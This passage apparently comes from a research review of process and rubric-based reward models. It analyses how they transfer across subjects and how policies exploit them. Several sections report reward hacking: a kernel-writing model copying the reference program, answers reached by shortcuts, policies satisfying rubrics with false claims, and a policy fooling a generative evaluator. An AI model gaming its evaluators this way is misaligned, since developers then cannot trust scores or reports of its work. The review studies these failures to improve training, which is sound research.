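|---|---|
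| Psychology | 3.6 points |
| Philosophy | 3.4 points |
| Health | 2.9 points |
| All subjects (VersaPRM, for comparison) | 2.7 points |
| Physics | 1.7 points |
| History | 1.2 points |

So a PRM trained only on psychology questions did better than VersaPRM, which was trained on every subject. The researchers conclude that models learn transferable skills from subjects heavy in logic but not from those heavy in facts. This fits philosophy and history, but it is odd to class psychology and health as more logical than physics. Their other explanation seems more plausible for physics. The starting model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics, so it had less to learn from physics traces. The training sets also differed in size, since Zeng and colleagues took up to 500 questions per subject but averaged 411.

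ContextPRM probably does not judge coherence alone. One of its successes was on a question about which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids. The correct answer is riboflavin, but the trace includes the claim that biotin is a crucial cofactor and ends with the conclusion that biotin is essential. ContextPRM scored the cofactor claim at 0.01, while VersaPRM scored it at 0.98. The claim is coherent with the step before it but false, so ContextPRM must have used factual knowledge to reject it.

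ContextPRM then gave a score of 1.0 to the conclusion that biotin is essential. This is expected of a PRM that scores transitions, because the conclusion does follow from the false claim. The trace still gets a low score under the minimum rule. Because ContextPRM reads only the previous step, it also can't detect that step 6 contradicts step 2 unless step 5 repeats the earlier statement. A policy trained on its scores could learn to exploit this.

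### Do familiar patterns explain both results?

Chen and colleagues suggest that their mathematics PRM works on code because PRMs prefer answers with similar underlying patterns. They describe each answer by how strongly it activates each weight θᵢ of a reference model F:

Aᵢ = |θᵢ · ∂F/∂θᵢ|.

This is roughly how much the model's output for that answer depends on the weight. Two answers count as similar if their lists of activations point in similar directions. The table compares answers to mathematics problems with answers to code problems, before and after a PRM selects among them.

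| Mathematics answers | Code answers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 26.75 |
| Selected | All | 29.07 |
| All | Selected | 29.42 |
| Selected | Selected | 30.95 |

Selecting answers with the PRM made them more alike across mathematics and code. In one example, the PRM also gave higher scores to responses that stop and reconsider earlier work. If this habit accompanies correct answers in both subjects, a PRM that rewards it will select well in both. In law, a policy can reconsider its argument at length and still get the rule wrong, so rewarding the habit would help little. This would explain why the PRM succeeded in code and failed in law.

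But the similarity scores have a simpler explanation. PRMs select correct answers more often than chance, and correct answers may resemble each other more than wrong ones do, regardless of what the PRM responds to. A fairer comparison would use only correct answers and check whether the ones the PRM selects still resemble each other more than the rest do.

Differences in knowledge could also explain both results. Chen and colleagues built their PRMs on a general model with 72 billion parameters, which had probably been trained on a lot of code. The PRMs that failed in law had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and several started from models specialised in mathematics. Zeng and colleagues found that a version of VersaPRM built on a Qwen mathematics model did worse than one built on a general Llama model, and they attribute this to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge. The two PRMs in their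 table that were trained on PRM800K show the same tendency. The Qwen PRM gained more in mathematics, but in other subjects it gained 0.7 points on average, compared with 1.1 for the Llama PRM.

Familiar patterns probably explain part of the success in code, but the failure in law seems to come at least as much from missing knowledge as from unfamiliar patterns. The task also matters, since mathematics PRMs added at most 1.1 points on MMLU-Pro's computer science questions, which require an answer rather than a program. Testing the 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM on legal traces would help separate these explanations. If it detected a changed legal fact in an otherwise identical trace, size and general knowledge would account for much of the difference.

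### Do outcome labels transfer more easily?

The survey by Zheng and colleagues rates ORMs above PRMs for generalisation. It argues that labelling an answer right or wrong means the same thing in any subject, whereas a PRM often needs a new definition of a step. For example, it considers a step in a mathematical derivation fundamentally different from a step in a program's execution. It also points out that dividing text at line breaks can cut across the structure of code.

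This example is the only direct support for the rating, and the survey reports no experiment comparing the two kinds of model in a new subject. Results from VersaPRM and from Chen and colleagues also suggest that step size is not always the main obstacle. VersaPRM split its traces at blank lines in all fourteen subjects and still improved on the majority vote in each, though the traces were short multiple-choice answers averaging about six steps. Chen and colleagues' mathematics PRM worked on code without any programming labels.

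Another problem with the argument is that outcome labels being easier to collect in a new subject doesn't mean that a trained ORM will transfer to it. Anyone with an answer key can label legal answers as right or wrong, but an ORM trained on mathematics would still need some legal knowledge to predict those labels. To test the survey's claim, researchers could train an ORM and a PRM from the same base model on the same mathematics traces and compare how well each selects legal answers.

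## Do criteria chosen for each problem transfer better than a fixed list?

A fixed list of criteria works only in subjects where its criteria correlate with good reasoning. Suppose a developer who works on arithmetic problems scores each step on two equally weighted criteria, "the step states a calculation" and "the step follows from the last". The constructed table applies this list to an arithmetic problem and to the legal question about an oral agreement to sell land.

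| Step | States a calculation | Follows from the last | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 6 = 42, so the total is 102. | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| 7 × 6 = 48, so the total is 100. | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Contracts for land must be in writing, so the buyer can't enforce this one. | no | yes | 0.5 |
| The buyer visited the land 2 + 3 = 5 times, so the contract is enforceable. | yes | no | 0.5 |

The list separates good steps from bad ones in arithmetic but gives both legal steps the same score. A policy trained on it could also raise the score of every sound legal step from 0.5 to 1.0 by adding an irrelevant sum. Criteria written for this question might instead be that the step identifies the writing requirement and that it applies the requirement correctly. The sound step would then score 1.0 and the unsound one 0.

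The two main ways to get criteria for each problem are to have a language model write new ones or have it choose from a large stored collection.

### The formal argument for adaptive criteria

The method in *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) asks a language model for criteria that suit each prompt, scores the whole answer on each criterion and adds up the weighted scores. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for why this should reduce reward hacking.

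Let R be the true quality of an answer, and let a reward model predict it with a weighted sum of criteria, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β. A criterion is relevant if its covariance with R is clearly different from zero, and spurious if it is close to zero. A criterion can be relevant in training and spurious elsewhere. For example, bullet points may accompany good answers to some questions but have nothing to do with the quality of a mathematical proof.

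The damage is easy to calculate for a single criterion. Scale R and the criterion c so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. With weight w, the mean squared error is

E[(R − wc)²] = 1 − 2wρ + w².

The best weight is w = ρ, which gives an error of 1 − ρ². If the correlation was 0.6 in training, the reward model uses a weight of 0.6.

| Correlation in the new subject | Error with the old weight | Error with the best new weight |
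|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 1.72 | 0.91 |

Predicting average quality for every answer gives an error of 1, so a criterion that no longer correlates with quality is worse than no criterion if its weight stays the same.

The first theorem from Gupta and colleagues compares two reward models with n criteria each, and concludes that a model with only relevant criteria has a lower error than one with some spurious criteria. Both models use the best weights for the subject, as in the last column of the table, so the theorem leaves out the harm done by old weights. It also assumes that all of CARMO's criteria are relevant, which is the point in doubt, because a language model that hasn't learned the writing requirement won't write a criterion about it.

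Even with that assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one list has a criterion that correlates with quality at 0.9 and another that is spurious. Its error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A second list has two relevant criteria, uncorrelated with each other, that each correlate with quality at 0.3. Its error is higher, at 1 − 0.3² − 0.3² = 0.82. The theorem would hold if the second list kept all the relevant criteria of the first and replaced the spurious ones with criteria that added information.

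The proof also assumes that spurious criteria are uncorrelated with relevant ones, which is necessary. Suppose a judge's thoroughness score equals quality plus length, and length is unrelated to quality. Length is then a spurious criterion, but subtracting it from the thoroughness score gives quality exactly. The further assumption that spurious criteria are independent of each other is unnecessary, because if each has zero covariance with R, so does any weighted sum of them.

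The second theorem shows that for any finite list of criteria, there is some possible R that no weighted sum of them can predict better than a constant. The theorem also applies to an adaptive evaluator, which gives each answer one number and so counts as a list with a single criterion. It therefore doesn't favour adaptive criteria. Gupta and colleagues only conjecture informally that adaptive criteria escape the problem, and they describe the theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of fixed criteria in practice.

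Experiments with CARMO give modest support for choosing criteria for each problem. On a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 93.3% of the time with CARMO, 91.4% with an earlier rubric-based prompt and 88.5% with a general judging prompt. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, GPT-4's accuracy was 78.0% with CARMO and 79.9% with the general prompt.

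Gupta and colleagues also trained policies on preferences labelled with CARMO, and these policies did somewhat better than ones trained on an existing dataset. But the training used a fixed set of answers for one epoch, which gives a policy little chance to find and exploit a weakness in the criteria.

### Choosing criteria for each step

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling*, apply adaptive criteria to individual steps. Their method, DG-PRM, works as follows:

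1. A judge model, GPT-4o, compares better and worse outputs and writes down criteria that explain the difference. A second GPT-4o prompt discards poor criteria.
2. The program compares the criteria's meanings with an embedding model, merges near-duplicates and groups the rest into a "reward tree", with broad criteria as parents and specific ones as children.
3. For each new step, a language model picks the relevant broad criteria and describes what needs closer inspection. The program adds the specific criteria that are closest to this description.
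4. A language model scores the step on each chosen criterion, with up to 20 earlier steps and their scores as context.

Each step received about 3.7 criteria on average. The criteria were mostly specific for chemistry steps and mostly broad for a set of school science questions.

To train a policy, DG-PRM uses Pareto dominance to form pairs of preferred and rejected steps. One candidate step dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The constructed example below shows three candidates for the next step in a legal answer, with their scores on two criteria.

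| Candidate | States the rule correctly | Applies it to the facts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

A dominates B, so training makes A more probable relative to B. C forms no such pair with A or B, because it scores best on the second criterion and worst on the first. Ranking by the mean would have put C above B, although C misstates the rule. Pareto dominance does not let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another.

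But no candidate dominates C either, so the method never rejects it. If a fourth candidate scored 0.2 and 0.9, training would favour C over it. Any step that scores highest on one criterion avoids rejection, however low its other scores are. A policy could therefore keep flawed steps from being rejected by scoring highest on whichever criterion is easiest.

Dominance also becomes rarer as the number of criteria grows. If scores on k criteria were unrelated and never tied, one of two candidates would dominate the other with probability 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 50% for two criteria and 12.5% for four. Yin and colleagues still used more than half of the sampled steps, probably because good steps tend to do well on several criteria and they could compare each candidate with several others.

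### How well does DG-PRM work?

On PRMBench, the benchmark of planted errors, Yin and colleagues compared DG-PRM with the same language models prompted to check each step. The last two columns cover steps with a missing condition or premise, one of the hardest kinds of error for earlier PRMs to detect.

| Model | Overall, prompted | Overall, DG-PRM | Missing premise, prompted | Missing premise, DG-PRM |
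|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 65.2 | 45.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 72.3 | 62.5 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.5 | 76.5 | 63.2 | 71.0 |

Some of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain may come from GPT-4o, which wrote the criteria and was the default scorer. GPT-4o also improved by 5.5 points, so explicit criteria seem to help even without help from a stronger model. People score 83.8 overall, well above the best result.

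These results cover only one subject, because Yin and colleagues built the tree for this test from MATH problems, which also make up PRMBench. To test transfer between subjects, they used criteria from the school science questions to train a policy on chemistry, and criteria from StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, to train one on ARC-c, a set of difficult science questions for schoolchildren. ORMs and simple judge prompts lost much of their benefit, and some of the resulting policies did worse than the untrained one. A judge that reasoned before its verdict transferred well to ARC-c but not to chemistry. DG-PRM transferred best to both.

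This is encouraging, but the subjects are closely related. Moving from mathematics to law would be a harder test, because DG-PRM can only select criteria for each step from the long, fixed list in its tree. If nobody has added a criterion about contract formalities, the program can't choose one.

A broader tree may reduce the problem. Yin and colleagues combined criteria from mathematics, science, chemistry and commonsense datasets and used them to train a policy for general conversation. This policy got a higher average rating than one trained with a tree built from conversations, with the clearest gains in mathematics and the humanities. VersaPRM's results also supported training on a variety of subjects.

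Instead of using Pareto dominance, an ablation paired the highest-scoring step with a random other step. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 4.0 points across all four datasets. The test sets are small, so the largest drop, on ARC-c, is about twelve questions. In another test, merging criteria too freely hurt performance because it removed the specific ones, while merging too little left duplicates that added noise.

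DG-PRM uses many tokens. Building the tree took about 7,000 input and 3,000 output tokens for each training example. Scoring then used about half as many tokens as asking a judge 50 times and taking a majority vote, and was 4.8 points better on PRMBench. If each of those 50 judgements uses about the same number of tokens, scoring with DG-PRM uses about as many as 25 of them. Reinforcement learning would repeat this scoring for every trace sampled in every update.

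### When generated criteria make a judge worse

A more basic problem with writing new criteria each time is that they can mislead the judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges picked the best answer with and without a rubric written for the question. It also tested a new alternative, Eval-Skill, which gives the judge one reusable set of instructions for each domain. RewardBench 2 is a newer, harder version of RewardBench.

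| Judge | Guidance | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | rubric written by Qwen3-8B | 50.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | rubric written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Eval-Skill | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | none | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | rubric written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.7% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eval-Skill | 86.8% | 93.8% |

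When a small model used its own rubrics, its judgements became clearly worse. Rubrics from a stronger model removed the loss but brought almost no improvement on average, and their effect varied widely by task. With DeepSeek's rubrics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 41.1% on precise instruction following but fell from 69.6% to 53.4% on safety questions. A checklist suits a prompt with explicit requirements, but for a dangerous request it may lead the model to prefer the more complete answer when the right response is to refuse.

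Yue and colleagues sampled Qwen3-8B's mistakes and had DeepSeek classify the faults in the rubrics. The most common were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24.1%). The researchers blame this mainly on generating the rubric without the answers, so the criteria can't be based on the differences between them that matter. They also argue that a plain list can't express conditions, such as checking safety first and considering completeness only if the request is harmless.

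Eval-Skill's instructions can include such conditions. For each domain, a stronger model reads 100 labelled cases and proposes several evaluation procedures. The program tests them on those cases, keeps the best and adds more detailed principles. Eval-Skill's advantage in the table comes partly from these labelled cases, which the rubric writers didn't have. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reusable criteria are better than criteria written for each problem from the same evidence.

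The instructions can also fail badly outside their domain. Yue and colleagues found that instructions developed for factual questions improved accuracy on those questions by 23.2% relative to accuracy without guidance. Instructions developed for judging whether an answer stays on topic lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 21.3%, which would take Qwen3-8B from 52.2% to about 41%. Instructions transferred much better between sets of mathematics and reasoning questions, where every combination improved accuracy by at least 9% over the same baseline. A single set of instructions for four mixed domains helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, which apparently had trouble following its branches.

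The objection applies less directly to DG-PRM, which chooses its criteria after seeing the step. Yue and colleagues also worked only with whole answers. They acknowledge that they have not verified whether Eval-Skill helps in reinforcement learning. Instead, they used it to choose among eight answers, and another judge usually preferred the answers chosen with it to those chosen without it.

### Policies can exploit rubrics written for each prompt

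Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained on a different rubric for every prompt still hack the reward, so adaptive criteria are not enough to prevent it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. A judge model decided which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models, used only for evaluation, judged the same answers against the same rubrics.

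Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training iterations, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

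The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, for example by giving credit for a drug and its dose when the answer named only the drug. In the second, it treated something implied as stated. In the third, it accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The proportions hardly changed with the judge or the stage of training, so the policy seems to have found more errors of the same kinds rather than new kinds.

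A better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

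Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to checking truth or avoiding faults. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding claims, and the trained policies did write longer answers with more false claims. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

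They also propose a warning sign that doesn't need stronger judges. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking at around the time scores from the stronger judges peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until, or nearly until, the end of training. Each setting had only one training run, so it is unclear how reliable this signal is.

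Scoring answers by a weighted sum of criteria can add to the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can then make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. If the critical criterion has weight 2 and three easy ones have weight 1 each, an answer that meets only the easy ones scores 3/5, compared with 2/5 for one that meets only the critical one. Summing step scores has the same weakness. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead tries to limit the judge's errors by using deterministic checks where possible and showing the judge only the evidence it needs for each criterion.

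### Does changing the criteria during training help?

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a simple way to vary the criteria during training. At each step, the program randomly ignores 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria. It scores all answers to that prompt in a given step on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model grade the policies on other benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger model's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger model's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

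| Policy | Medical, all criteria | Medical, half ignored | Science, all criteria | Science, half ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. The 8B policy's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. This is expected mathematically, because before rescaling, ignoring criteria at random changes the average advantage of one answer over another only by a constant factor. A trick that satisfies many criteria therefore still raises the reward, although one that depends on a single criterion does so less reliably.

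Duplicate criteria also weaken the effect. If three criteria express the same requirement and the program ignores each with probability 0.5, it ignores all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that groups similar criteria and ignores them together, which improved the stronger model's scores further. Yang's and Mahmoud's teams both include researchers at Scale AI and use the same rubric collection, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence.

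Choosing criteria based on each step, as DG-PRM does, could also create a new weakness, because a policy might learn to write steps that are judged by easy criteria. A legal step written as a summary of the facts might be checked for clarity but not for whether it applies the right rule. Writing the criteria from the prompt alone would prevent this, but Yue and colleagues found those rubrics the most likely to miss what matters. A compromise would be to choose the criteria after seeing several candidates and apply the same ones to all of them.

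None of the experiments described here tested this weakness. Mahmoud's and Yang's teams trained with rubrics but scored whole answers. Yin and colleagues scored steps, but they trained on preference pairs and didn't check for reward hacking. The closest step-level case is the video-editing agent that used up its turns on habits its judge rewarded. Those habits were worth rewarding early in a task but harmful near the end, so criteria for steps may need to change with the time remaining as well as with the subject.

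## Do outcome checks and retrained evaluators stop the exploitation?

The simplest way to stop a policy from exploiting a PRM is to leave the PRM out of training. DeepSeek did this for its first reasoning models, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek's researchers thought PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

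They report no measurements from their PRM experiments and caution that their failures don't prove the approach can't work. They cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who studied outcome reward models, for the claim about reward hacking.

DeepSeek-R1 gives much stronger evidence for the alternative, rule-based rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned reasoning from two such rewards, for correct answers and for following the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during a run of 10,400 training steps. By contrast, PURE's policy, trained on step scores alone, collapsed at training step 270.

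Policies can exploit outcome checks too. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. When a model can't write a correct kernel, copies may be the only attempts that earn a reward, so training reinforces them. A stronger model rewrote only the easy operations and left the important ones unchanged, so the researchers gave zero reward to any answer that used the reference library's functions.

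*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploit flaws in tool-use tasks. The rate was 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. Outcome rewards may explain the gap, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

An answer check also gives full credit to a correct answer that the policy guessed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in science and mathematics. They count a solution as a shortcut if it reaches the right answer but replaces an essential step with guessing, searching or recall that doesn't establish the answer. For example, a model asked to identify a thallium salt recalled thallium sulphate and checked that the metal made up 81% of the mass, but never calculated the percentage for the other candidate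 salts.

Another of their examples is debatable. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied primes until the product matched. The match proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorisation, although Ren and colleagues call the method a shortcut.

Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. GPT-4.1 reached 44.1% of its correct answers by shortcuts, the highest share of any model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (8.2%). A panel of judge models flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam questions.

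The panel agreed with experts on 75.4% of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because the panel flagged fewer solutions than the experts did. But with these error rates, the panel would overstate any true shortcut rate below about 30%. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of legitimate solutions on the easy problems, since it flagged almost nothing there.

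They also told three models to derive their answers rigorously or abstain. Under the strictest instructions, the shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the lost accuracy came from shortcuts, but the instructions also prevented some legitimate solutions.

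Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on outcome rewards causes the shortcuts, but they ran no training experiment to test this. With this kind of training, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and a derived answer gets no more reward than a guessed one. Their comparison of model versions gave mixed results. Shortcut rates fell across successive GPT and Gemini models. For Claude Opus, the rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

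Adding an ordinary PRM would not necessarily help, because a numerical search can be free of errors at every step. Ren and colleagues tried a step checker on 226 correct answers. It found nothing wrong with 14.7% of the shortcut solutions, but it flagged 53.0% of the legitimate ones for local slips. (They put its precision at about 42%, although these rates imply about 60%.)

### Are PRMs easier to exploit than outcome rewards?

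Surveys and research papers disagree about whether PRMs are safer than outcome rewards because "outcome reward" can mean either a check against a known answer or a learned outcome reward model (ORM). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* compares PRMs with answer checks in mathematics and code, and concludes that a PRM adds a new way to cheat. Lightman and colleagues argued that PRMs were safer, but they compared theirs with a learned ORM. A learned ORM can overrate a wrong answer that a reliable check would reject, so a PRM could be harder to exploit than the ORM and still easier than the check.

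DeepSeek rejected both ORMs and PRMs as learned reward models for reasoning tasks, so its decision doesn't favour ORMs over PRMs. In the early training experiment by Gao, Xu and colleagues, an ORM was harmless but raw PRM scores were harmful. That failure depended on summing the scores, so it doesn't establish that PRMs are always easier to exploit.

Answer checks also work only when a task has an answer that can be checked. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a language model can reliably compare short answers with a reference, but that this works poorly for long-form writing. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep using a learned scorer during training while limiting the damage it can do.

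### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right

One remedy is a gate, which ignores the reasoning score unless the answer passes its check. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, applied this to programming, using a method they earlier called Posterior-GRPO. The reward is

R = R_format + R_outcome + (R_process if R_outcome = 1, otherwise 0).

R_format is 1 if the output has the required structure, and R_outcome is 1 if the code passes every test. R_process is a single score between 0 and 1 for all the reasoning before the code. The scorer is therefore not strictly a PRM, but the gate would work the same way with step scores.

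A language model generated the scorer's training data by writing reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a subtly damaged one. The scorer was trained to rank the better version higher, but it picked the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 test pairs, where chance is 50%.

Even this scorer was useful with the gate. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on the code benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on test results and format alone, and 58.5% with the gated reasoning reward. The scorer was trained only on programming problems, but it also helped in mathematics, where average accuracy on three benchmarks was 51.5% with it and 48.0% without it. On one of the three, AIME 2024, the gain was two problems out of thirty.

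Fan and colleagues also added the reasoning score without the gate. The score rose almost to 1.0 within 50 training steps, while performance on the code problems stagnated. A wrong program still could not receive more reward than a correct one, because the reasoning score was worth at most 1 point and passing the tests was worth 1. The policy probably learned to raise the reasoning score because only that score distinguishes the sampled programs when they all fail. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the gate.

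The comparison covered 500 steps, and the mathematics run with the gate lasted 900, so the gate has had a reasonably long test. But it only stops rewards for reasoning that leads to failed programs. A policy can still put whatever reasoning the scorer overrates before a correct program, and test results alone wouldn't reveal this.

The training algorithm may make this worse. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek and Fan's team both used, samples several answers to a problem and converts each reward r into an advantage:

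A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose all the sampled programs are correct, and half have reasoning scores of 0.50 and half 0.52. Standardising gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half the programs had failed and half had passed, with no reasoning score. Fan and colleagues see it as a benefit that the policy can keep learning from problems it always solves, but a difference of 0.02 from such a weak judge may be noise.

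### Retraining the scorer alongside the policy

A fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the policy's traces move away from the scorer's training data. Retraining it on new traces could correct this, but labelling every step each time would be very expensive. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li et al., 2024) introduces the implicit PRM, which learns to score steps from labels for whole answers.

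They start with two copies of a language model, and train one while keeping the other fixed as a reference. If π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to a trace y, the score of the whole trace is

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β is a constant. Training raises this score for traces with right answers and lowers it for traces with wrong ones.

A language model's probability for a trace is the product of its probabilities for each step given the earlier ones. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so each step contributes

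r_t = β log [π(y_t | earlier steps) / π_ref(y_t | earlier steps)].

Yuan's team used β = 0.05. For example, if the reference model gives a step a probability of 0.20 and the trained model gives it 0.30, the step's reward is 0.05 × log 1.5, or about 0.02. If the trained model gives it 0.10, the reward is about −0.035.

Adding up the rewards to step t gives a running score q_t. Yuan and colleagues prove that

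q_t = β log (average of exp(r(y)/β)),

where the average is over complete traces that the reference model could write from that point. The proof is short. By definition, exp(r(y)/β) equals π(y)/π_ref(y). In the average, the reference model's probabilities for the remaining steps cancel, and the trained model's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1. What remains is the ratio for the steps so far, which is exp(q_t/β).

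The running score therefore always lies between the average and the maximum of the possible continuations' scores, much as soft Monte Carlo labels use the average outcome and hard ones use the maximum. But the equation holds for any two language models, even before training. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the score for the whole trace, but both can still be inaccurate. If the model overrates a wrong answer, the equation spreads that error over the answer's steps.

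On MATH, the implicit PRM outperformed the team's own version of Math-Shepherd. Collecting step labels for Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computation as training an ORM, and adding those labels to the implicit PRM's training did not improve it further. These tests used best-of-N selection, so they did not measure whether individual steps were sound or whether the implicit PRM could be exploited in training.

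PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. It labels the policy's new traces by checking their answers, then uses these labels to update the scorer alongside the policy. If the policy finds a trick that leads to wrong answers, the next updates can teach the scorer to penalise it. The updates can't correct a trick that accompanies right answers, and the method doesn't work without an answer check.

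*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared PRIME with other rewards on six mathematics benchmarks. PRIME averaged 44.5%, compared with 43.7% for the answer check alone. Updating the scorer may have prevented a collapse, but it added little accuracy in this comparison. Choudhury's agent improved much more when he retrained its PRM on new games, though in separate rounds rather than continuously.

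Adversarial training searches for weaknesses in the PRM without waiting for the policy to discover them. In the version that Juneja and colleagues proposed in November 2025, a generator is trained to write flawed steps that the PRM accepts, and the PRM is trained to reject them, so the training examples get harder as the PRM improves. This extends Shihab and Afrin's repair, which used a fixed set of exploits, but a policy may still find flaws that the generator missed. The method also needs a reliable way to tell whether a generated step is wrong, or the PRM will learn to reject unusual but valid steps.

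### Evaluators that reason before scoring

R-PRM and GenPRM, both from 2025, are generative PRMs, which write an analysis before they give a score. The analysis lets the evaluator redo a calculation or check an assumption, but requires much more computation per trace.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues used both of them to choose among the same answers to 500 MATH problems. The table also includes an ordinary PRM and the conditional model described below, which the team trained itself.

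| Selection method | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| R-PRM | 49.8% | 51.2% |
| GenPRM | 50.8% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary PRM | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| Conditional model | 53.0% | 56.4% |

In this test, writing out the analysis gave no advantage over an ordinary PRM. But the training data and base models differed, and the test checked only final answers.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is more worrying. In *ScalePRM*, the policy learned to fool a generative PRM until the researchers added format rules. The evaluator can also hack its own training reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded an evaluator for writing critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points it covered, the evaluator wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also penalised irrelevant points worked at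 first, but late in training the evaluator began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose as its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues address a different weakness, the loose connection between step scores and the final answer. Their model predicts h_t, the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that none of the earlier steps did. The probability that the trace is still on course after step t is then

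S_t = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_t),

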